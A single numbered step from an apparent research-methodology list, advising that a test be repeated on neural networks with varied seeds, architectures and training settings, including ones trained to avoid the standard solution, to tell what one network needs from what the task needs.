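12. **Repeat the whole test on networks with different seeds, architectures and training settings.** Include networks trained to avoid the standard solution. This separates what one network needs from what the task needs.
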